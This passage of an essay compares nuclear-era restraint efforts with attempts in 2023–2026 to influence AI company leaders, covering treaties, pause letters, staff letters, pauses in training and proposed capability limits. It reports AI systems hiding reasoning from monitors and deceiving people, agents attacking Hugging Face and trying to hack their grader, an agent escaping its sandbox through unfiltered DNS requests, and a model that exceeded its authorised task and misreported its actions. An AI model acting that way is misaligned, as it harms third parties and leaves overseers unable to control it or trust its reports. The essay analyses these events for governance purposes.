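| Staff | Bound by wartime secrecy | Free to resign, and freer to speak | Easier | Harder if only one company changes |
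| Leaders | Politicians who relied on advisers | Often founders who know the technology | Easier to convince of the danger, not always to act | Depends on who controls the company |
| Visible catastrophe | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Nothing on that scale | Harder | Harder |
| Verification | Tests and large plants were hard to hide | Inspectors can count chips, but software is easy to copy | Harder | Harder |
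| Commercial value | Unclear | Very large | Harder | Harder |

### Companies, governments and rivals

Truman had final authority over using the bomb, so scientists who disagreed with him had no higher authority to appeal to. The head of an AI company, by contrast, has to obey national laws. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) suggests this could make cooperation on AI easier than it was on nuclear weapons. States often break treaties, but even a country with little AI industry can impose a billion-dollar fine on a company such as Google. People who can't persuade a company leader can therefore lobby a legislature, as the young atomic scientists did against the May-Johnson bill.

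Governments may not want to use this power. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) describes a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI. Outside the European Union, governments have hesitated to pass new laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage. They have also lost much of the expertise. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from about 20 per cent two decades ago. In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

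Private ownership may not last either. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, October 2026) argues that oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) takes the opposite side. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to become more involved as the technology grows more powerful, and call it dangerous to design rules on the assumption that they won't. A government takeover could cancel a company's promises to its staff, and might also restore some of the wartime limits on what researchers can say. Physicists lost control of their own censorship scheme in much the same way after 1940.

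Competition is the biggest obstacle to restraint by any one AI company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies all train frontier models. In 2024 rivals could often reproduce a new AI achievement within months, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. A leader asked to hold back can expect that doing so would let others catch up or pull ahead, and can give this as a reason to refuse.

In this respect, AI development resembles the situation in the spring of 1939 more than the Manhattan Project. Szilard's plan to delay publication needed the consent of several independent laboratories, and it collapsed when Joliot-Curie's laboratory refused. Szilard did not have to change any government's policy, but he could not order or pay Joliot-Curie to cooperate. AI companies that want a joint limit have the same problem, with far more money at stake.

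Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that today's great powers had less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union had in the 1940s. That may still be true, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2021, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes this policy as the beginning of a non-proliferation regime.

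### Stronger models that the public can't use

In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe reasonably called AI more international, broadly held and public than nuclear technology had been. Researchers had published most of their early papers and code, but by late 2026 developers were keeping their best work to themselves. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

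This secrecy is much narrower than the bomb project's. Everyone knows that AI exists, so campaigners can appeal to voters, which Szilard could not do before Hiroshima. But people outside the companies can't test the models that worry employees most. The Franck Report was similarly limited, because it was written away from Los Alamos, and it underestimated the first bombs. Insiders who have seen the models can argue from evidence that outsiders lack, and a company leader can more easily dismiss everyone else as uninformed.

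Scholars disagree about what nuclear secrecy achieved. Hatz contrasts Grace, who found that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success, with Ord, who stresses how much Soviet spies learned. Ord concludes that an AI developer shouldn't put off safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system, because even with security as good as at Los Alamos, rivals would learn the main ideas and leave little time for the work. Zaidi and Dafoe worry more that secrecy harms discussion inside organizations and makes it harder for rivals to trust one another. If a company promises to limit a model that nobody outside can see, outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps the promise.

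### Many decisions instead of one

The scientists of 1945 had to influence one decision, and most of them learned too late that officials had already made it. AI companies make a new release decision with every model. If employees lose an argument about one release, they can use what happens afterward as evidence in the next one.

Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American President, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. In both cases one person can make a decision that affects millions of people. The harm from AI would usually come later and less directly, when someone misuses a model the company has released. This gives the company some time to correct a mistake, but only if it still controls the model. Once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned), it can't get the copies back.

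Because AI leaders decide about releases repeatedly, it is easier to persuade them to hold back once but harder to sustain that restraint, since delaying one model doesn't commit them to delaying the next. Release may also be the wrong decision to focus on. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping frontier models for internal use only, and some insiders want the companies to stop training new ones, according to Mills. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If so, the decision to train a model matters at least as much as the decision to release it. The training decision is closer to the 1949 debate about whether to build the hydrogen bomb than to the 1945 debate about whether to use a finished weapon.

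### Researchers who can leave

In August 1945 Szilard could not publish his petition, and Rotblat had risked arrest if he discussed his views on the bomb. AI researchers take smaller risks, but most of the people who spoke to Mills did so anonymously. Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads research on making AI systems do what people intend, warned publicly in September 2026 that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. He was quoting an essay by his chief executive, Dario Amodei, so his warning is weak evidence of how freely employees can contradict their leaders.

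AI researchers can also leave to join or start a competing company, whereas no physicist could have started a second Manhattan Project. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Sutskever left it in 2024 to start another company. Valuable employees therefore have bargaining power that the Met Lab's scientists never had, because a leader who ignores them may lose them to a competitor.

AI researchers' freedom to leave also weakens restraint by a single company. If researchers persuade their employer to delay a model for six months, colleagues who dislike the delay can join a rival and help it move faster. If the cautious researchers lose the argument and resign, the company has fewer people left to object next time. Starting a new company may spread safer methods, but it also adds a competitor.

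Employees have sometimes won a concession and later lost it. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon programme that could have improved the targeting of drone strikes. Google let the project lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

### Leaders who are founders

Roosevelt and Truman needed scientists to tell them what a bomb could do. Amodei was an AI researcher before he ran a company, and Altman has worked with leading researchers since he helped found OpenAI. Nobody has to spend months convincing leaders like these that the technology might be dangerous. OpenAI's founders called for international inspection in 2023.

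This makes access and agreement easier to get, but also less valuable. An adviser who gets a founder to agree that superintelligence is risky may have told him nothing new. It is harder to get him to act when he would lose money or a lead over rivals. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared that they would put profit first.

A founder with technical knowledge can also be harder to advise, because he may prefer his own judgement. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, found little compromise or humility in the technology industry, as Chesterman notes in a review of her book. A founder with firm control can adopt a proposal quickly, but he or a successor can drop it just as quickly.

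### No AI Hiroshima

Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what the bomb could do. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe warned that governments might have to act before any such harm was visible. Without a disaster, it is harder to turn private worry into public pressure.

The risks seem less far-fetched than they did in 2021. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Her sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it. Evidence like this may persuade a technically trained leader, but voters can't see it for themselves, and many will find the danger hard to picture.

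But a catastrophe doesn't reliably lead to controls. Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it is too simple to say the shock of the bombings convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Many people in the early nuclear age thought the spread was unavoidable, and the IAEA was not established until 1957. Hiroshima also made Stalin speed up his nuclear programme. A serious AI accident could likewise lead one government to impose limits and another to race for the same capability.

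### Checking what others are doing

The 1963 test ban lasted partly because countries could detect a nuclear explosion from far away. Training an AI model leaves no fallout to detect, and software and data are easy to copy, so most verification proposals concentrate on the specialized chips that developers need in large numbers. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips, which gives governments a convenient place to apply controls. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson answer the complaint that AI is intangible by pointing out that all computing takes space and energy.

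The works that Hatz reviewed disagree about whether this is enough. Baker argues that governments could reduce the difficulties to a level they have handled in nuclear arms control if they prepare the methods early and focus on hardware. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on hardware, but note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Someone who steals a model's weights can also avoid the expensive training that the controls are meant to catch.

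Technical progress would also make any fixed limit less effective. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. Suppose a treaty bans unapproved training runs that cost more than $100 million, roughly what a frontier model required in 2024. Two years later, a developer could train an equally capable model for $10 million, and after four years for $1 million. The treaty would then need a limit one hundred times lower to cover the same model, and inspectors would have many more sites to watch. Limits on uranium could remain more stable because no discovery has reduced the critical mass by nearly as much.

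Inspection could also expose secrets. Missiles remain useful after inspectors count them, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a cyber weapon is of little use once a rival knows about it. The Soviet Union raised a similar objection in 1946, that inspectors looking for violations would learn where to attack.

### What restraint would cost

Atomic energy earned almost nothing in 1945, so the Acheson-Lilienthal plan could hand most of it to an international body before many businesses depended on it. AI already has paying customers. Anthropic has also gone public, as Mills notes, so its leaders now answer to shareholders.

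Byrnes worried that Congress would ask what its two billion dollars had bought. An AI company's leader faces a similar question from investors every quarter, and an unreleased model earns nothing from customers. Anthropic told Mills that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. Such a delay shows that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. A permanent limit would cost far more, and shareholders could object to it each year.

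Commercial companies also face pressures that Truman did not, since they can lose customers and be ordered by courts to pay damages. One work in the review by Hatz draws on the special liability rules for nuclear power, which often hold a plant's operator responsible for an accident and require insurance. A similar rule for AI could make caution cheaper than recklessness, and it would also apply to a leader's successor.

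### Reviving the 1946 plan

Some researchers think these differences make international ownership worth considering again. Emery-Xu and colleagues adapt the Acheson-Lilienthal plan into an "International Monopoly" on the most powerful AI. An international body would control the supply of advanced chips, as the Atomic Development Authority would have controlled uranium. Governments and companies could still write code and analyse data, but training the most powerful models would require the international body's involvement.

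The case for giving an international body a monopoly on large AI training runs closely follows the reasoning of Oppenheimer's board. Inspectors would struggle to decide whether a large run had an acceptable purpose, so the rules would forbid anyone else from doing runs above a certain size. A monopoly might suit AI even better than it suited uranium. If large developers keep gaining an advantage from their size, the international body could pull so far ahead that competitors would give up.

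A powerful government might capture such a body and use it against everyone else. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest that training runs could require digital keys held by several major powers, or that the data centres could be built where any of those powers could destroy them. The second idea is similar to the 1946 proposal to spread atomic plants among several countries. But Oppenheimer's board relied on the fact that a country that seized a plant would need a year or more to make a useful number of bombs. Someone who stole a finished AI model and had enough chips could use it almost immediately, so other countries would have little time to respond.

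An agreement of this kind has little historical precedent. Emery-Xu and his co-authors found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They exclude the ABM Treaty because, in their view, it restricted defences that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look practical. They conclude that it is too soon to say whether a monopoly, inspections or a limit on the number of countries with advanced AI is most feasible.

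Others propose to stop the most dangerous work instead of sharing it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) would cap the computation in a training run, track chips and ban some research. In November 2025 they thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but they admitted that the political will did not exist and that further progress in AI could make the plan less effective.

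Sceptics doubt that either approach will find enough support. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers traditional arms control a poor fit and suggests an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses. Chesterman notes that UN members did not mention an AI agency when they adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024. The IAEA is a weaker precedent than its admirers suggest, because its inspections apply mainly to smaller powers, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China.

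The best opportunity to agree on limits may come before anyone knows who will win. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a company or country that is unsure of its position has a reason to accept limits that protect the loser, and loses interest as its lead becomes clear. By 1946 the United States was clearly ahead. Today's leading AI companies are much more evenly matched, so they have a better reason to agree to common limits, provided each can tell whether the others are complying.

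## 2023–2026: Attempts to influence the leaders of AI companies

Since 2023, scientists, company directors, employees and governments have all tried to change what the heads of AI companies do. The table lists eight attempts, assessed by the same tests as the atomic scientists' attempts, and the nuclear case each most resembles. Many entries are matters of judgement, and the last four could soon change.

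| Attempt | Nearest nuclear case | Access | Timing | Fit with leaders' aims | Adoption | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Szilard's petition | Yes, by publication | Early | Poor | None | None |
| OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman, November 2023 | Stimson, who held office but lacked support | Legal authority over the company | Late; staff and investors already relied on Altman | Poor | For five days | Reversed |
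| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | Protests against the May-Johnson bill's secrecy rules | Yes, by publication | After OpenAI had begun to give way | Mixed | Partial | Partly in California law |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Advice against the hydrogen bomb | Yes, by publication | Before anyone had built it | Poor | None | None |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | Franck Report | Yes; several leaders signed | Before AI research was fully automated | Close | Unclear | Too early to judge |
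| Internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Technical advice on the test ban | Official | Before release | Close to OpenAI's stated standards | Full, for one model | Successor released in November |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Truman, Attlee and King's declaration of 1945 | Official | After several security incidents | Apparently close | Promised | First deadline is 31 December |
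| Shared capability limits, November 2026 | Szilard's 1939 plan to delay publication | Yes; company leaders proposed them | Before superintelligence | Close for OpenAI, partial for Anthropic | None yet | Too early to judge |

### Two appeals from outside

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The signers wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

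No leading company paused. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and in July Musk announced his own AI company. Officials had kept Szilard's petition from Truman, but any AI leader could read this letter the day it appeared. Lack of access therefore can't explain why it failed. The signers asked competitors to give up something valuable and had no way to make them do it.

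Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later gave a different reason. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He thought trying to make them safe was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

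This is a reasonable objection to a pause for laboratory research, but it is weaker against the letter as a whole, because the signers also wanted companies to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety rules that outside auditors would check. That work did not require more capable models, and the companies were still discussing it in December 2026. Amodei's essay is also poor evidence of what the leaders were thinking in 2023, because he wrote it more than three years later, as the head of a company that had not paused.

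The institute tried again in October 2025 with a shorter statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signers were unusually varied in their politics and professions, and included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and none of those companies adopted the ban. Like most of the General Advisory Committee in 1949, the signers failed to persuade decision-makers to renounce something before anyone had built it.

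### The OpenAI board uses its authority

Unlike petitioners, OpenAI's non-profit board had legal control of the company. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted him out, also signed the letter. Many employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of those four directors left the board.

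Burja and Lerangis concluded from the atomic scientists' failures that only the decision-maker can reliably affect decisions. By OpenAI's own rules the board was the decision-maker, but its decision to fire Sam Altman lasted less than a week. Unlike Truman, who could order soldiers to deliver a bomb, the directors could not order engineers to stay. Burja and Lerangis could reply that the staff and investors were the real decision-makers, since the company was worth very little without them. That may be right, but it means that a person's formal position is a weaker guide to their power than the claim suggests.

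But the case is a poor test of whether a board can enforce caution. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for part of those five days, said that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's review reached a similar conclusion in March 2024 and attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust. The directors also explained very little in public, so employees who might have sympathized had no reason to take their side. An argument about safety might have won over some of them.

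In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated social purpose as well as profit. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint directors. It could in principle remove a chief executive again, but directors now know that opposition from staff may force them to reverse the decision.

### The "right to warn" letter

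In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a more modest request. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism and to set up an anonymous way to report risks to directors, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public if those channels failed. Six of the 13 were anonymous.

The atomic scientists had fought over the same issue in 1945, when they opposed the secrecy rules in the May-Johnson bill. Changing such rules is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than holding back a model, and the employees got part of what they wanted. After bad publicity, OpenAI had already told former staff in May that it would not enforce terms under which they could lose their shares for criticizing it. The letter can't have caused that concession, but it may have made the concession harder to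 withdraw.

A California law signed in September 2025 went further. Since January 2026, it has protected certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to officials or within the company, and it has required an anonymous internal reporting channel. It does not protect employees who warn the public, which the 13 had also asked for. Legislators had heard requests like theirs from many other people. The law's protections should still last if a chief executive stops supporting them, because a company can't repeal a law.

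### A dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, to let it use the company's model Claude for any lawful purpose. He refused to drop Anthropic's bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge temporarily blocked these measures in March.

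In July 1945, 18 scientists at Oak Ridge also wanted to set conditions on the use of the bomb they were helping to build. They could not enforce them because the Army owned the bomb. Anthropic owned its model and could refuse, though it risked losing government business. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their own leaders to hold to the same limits. Almost immediately, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar restrictions. The speed of that deal shows that one company's refusal may achieve little when the customer can go to a competitor.

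### The staff letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, many more employees were willing to sign their names. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,171.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow the whole field deliberately. Its signers worried that AI would soon automate AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wanted the ability to slow down, but did not say when anyone should use it. Their request was narrower than the call to slow AI down described in ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

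Some of them were thinking of the nuclear case. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that no company or country was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Amodei signed the letter, as did Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The atomic scientists never had signatories in comparable positions. James Franck had to leave his report with an assistant in Washington, whereas the AI companies' employees had persuaded, or simply agreed with, several of the people who ran their companies. But the letter was easy for a chief executive to sign, because it asked the government to deal with the competition that discouraged delay and didn't require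 the companies to promise any delay themselves.

The letter's effect is unclear. When Amodei published his own plan in September, he used the letter's title as his slogan and linked to it, but he attributed his change of mind to two other things. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, without being asked, and had also tried to hack the program that was grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over much of the internet.

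If his account is accurate, events persuaded him more than his employees' signatures did. The letter may still have mattered by showing him that rivals' senior scientists would welcome a proposal.

### OpenAI stops training twice

The Hugging Face attack also led OpenAI to slow its AI training. Heath reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), that the company had paused work on training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said it was acting to make sure the technology was safe (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

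Despite the improvements that followed, on 20 September an agent that was supposed to be searching for information got out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers train and test models. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, the sandbox blocked ordinary internet access but did not properly filter requests to the DNS, the system that looks up website addresses. The agent used those requests to reach a public chatbot. An automatic monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

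OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) linked the pause to the failure of the upgrades made after the first attack. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest model and running it with tools. The company said it would not restart the training run involved and would begin a new one with more safety measures. ChatGPT and its other public products kept working.

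Anthropic took similar steps on a smaller scale. It had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had escaped from badly configured test environments. It moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, and paused some training it considered non-essential.

These were the companies' own decisions. Employees had asked for tools to slow the field three weeks before OpenAI's first pause, but the timing doesn't show that the request led to the pause, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to stop after its agents attacked another company. Fear of lawsuits or new laws may also have contributed.

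### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed a high level of deception and would go beyond what users had asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorized task and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

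OpenAI's cancellation of a new model is the clearest case so far of an AI company giving up a finished product because of its own safety tests. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's story, says that researchers raised concerns during internal testing. No public account shows whether they had to argue with reluctant executives or whether the executives agreed as soon as they saw the results.

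Either way, the researchers were in a better position than the Franck committee. The company had asked them a technical question, they answered before it acted, and it had a standard to compare their answer with. Eisenhower's experts had a similar advantage in 1958, when he needed to know whether instruments could detect secret nuclear tests. An unreliable agent is also a bad product, so caution was partly in the company's commercial interest.

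OpenAI has kept to its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but by November 2026 it had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. The new model may have met the company's standard, so its release doesn't show that OpenAI had abandoned that standard. Still, shelving one model gained a delay of weeks. A spokesperson told Mills that OpenAI's new safety requirements could slow its releases. The result will be more durable if those requirements also stop a model that customers badly want.

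By then, many employees at both companies were worried about models much stronger than this one. A researcher told Mills that if companies made models smarter than people, the models would "be able to trick us successfully", and many existing safeguards would stop working. Some who wanted to keep the strongest models for internal use thought the companies could still sell products based on them for science, mathematics and other fields.

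These employees could raise their doubts with colleagues and managers, but several also spoke to a reporter. This suggests some thought internal argument was not working, though people also talk to reporters to win an ongoing argument. Mills published her story on 24 November. It is too early to say whether the staff's doubts will keep any model from release, and outsiders might never find out if they did.

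### Letting outsiders in

In his September essay, Amodei made one promise that Anthropic could keep without anyone else's consent. The company would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it followed its own safety rules and report incidents. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. As a second step, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, though he warned that some forms of cooperation would be legally difficult without government support. The third step was an agreement that included authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone could verify it.

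Altman and Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He had reason to be suspicious, since a limit on further progress can protect whoever is ahead. It can also give slower companies time to catch up, which may be one reason Anthropic's rivals liked the idea. But Amodei also asked governments to require the same access at every frontier company, so his plan did not rely on self-regulation alone.

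*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, shows what outside access can achieve and its limits. METR investigated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR says it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster.

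Manhattan Project officials had also censored the Franck Report before it appeared in 1946, and some of their cuts were political. Unlike Franck's group, METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know what to be cautious about, but they still can't check the conclusions themselves. METR's evaluators could inform Anthropic's leaders and the public, but Amodei's plan gives evaluators like them no power to stop a training run.

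Anthropic has also begun to publish figures regularly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic says it plans to place evaluators from several organizations inside the company but has not yet done so.

In November Amodei turned to legislation with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles. Three would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The other two would set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and provide for pacing the field as a whole. A law would make Anthropic's voluntary steps harder for its rivals and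 Amodei's successors to undo. Congress had not passed one by early December.

### The White House Accord

The US government is relying for now on voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies and President Trump signed on 29 September. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

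The Accord came only days after OpenAI's second pause, when Amodei was already asking for outside checks. The companies may have signed because they agreed with its aims, because they wanted to avoid a stricter law, or because refusing a president is risky. Their public support is consistent with all three reasons. It is also not known whether the staff letter influenced the White House. The employees had asked for an international effort to make slowing down possible, and audits of American companies are at most a first part of such an effort.

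The Accord resembles the declaration of November 1945, in which Truman, Attlee and King called for a UN commission on atomic energy before anyone had worked out the details. The plan that followed mattered more than the declaration. The auditors' usefulness will likewise depend on what they are allowed to see and publish, and on what happens if a company fails an audit.

Voluntary commitments in AI have a mixed record. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised President Biden that they would test their models for dangers before release. Biden built on those promises in an executive order that October, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Some companies continued the testing anyway. The first deadline is still weeks away, so nobody can yet judge whether the companies will keep the new promises or whether a later president will hold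 them to it.

### The proposal to limit capabilities

The most ambitious proposal of 2026 came from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In late November he proposed that developers agree on common limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

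As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model by having it guess the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of writing. If the model gives the correct words the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its average loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. If better training raises the probability to one in 10, the perplexity falls to 10. A limit would therefore be a floor, and companies would agree not to train a model that scored below it.

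Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. The same gaps made Bohr's 1944 memorandum hard to act on. However, Bohr was leaving such questions to statesmen, while Altman and Brockman run one of the companies that would have to obey the limit.

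OpenAI already supported the general idea. Its 2023 *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year, and its 2025 *AI progress and recommendations* called on the leading laboratories to adopt shared safety principles. The company held this view for more than three years while it kept training stronger models. The new elements in 2026 were a specific measure, OpenAI's own data and two pauses in training. OpenAI said the second pause had come at "a real competitive cost". Its security failures and its employees' worries probably made the proposal more urgent, but OpenAI has not said that either caused it.

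Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He also gave three reasons why loss alone would make a bad limit.

Loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki had already admitted that his measure missed such progress, so the two scientists agreed about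 this problem.

Kaplan thought companies could also cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, with almost no downside. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which a company could surely make extremely capable. Such a model would treat every word containing a Z as nearly impossible, so it would do badly at predicting ordinary text. They still thought a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, though not as good as other ways of slowing the field.

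Kaplan's last objection was that companies would respond to a limit on the first stage of training by putting more effort into the second, reinforcement learning. He considers this stage riskier because a model can learn to win rewards in ways its developers never intended. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. He therefore wanted companies to also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to escape monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

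His objections are technically strong, but they also happen to suit Anthropic, because a more complicated set of measures takes longer to agree on. Still, publishing the company's figures was a concession, since AI laboratories rarely release such data and no common limit is possible unless they do.

Szilard's 1939 plan required laboratories to publish less, while a capability limit requires AI developers to publish more and then to halt development when a measurement reaches the limit. By 5 December, two of the leading developers had met the publication requirement.
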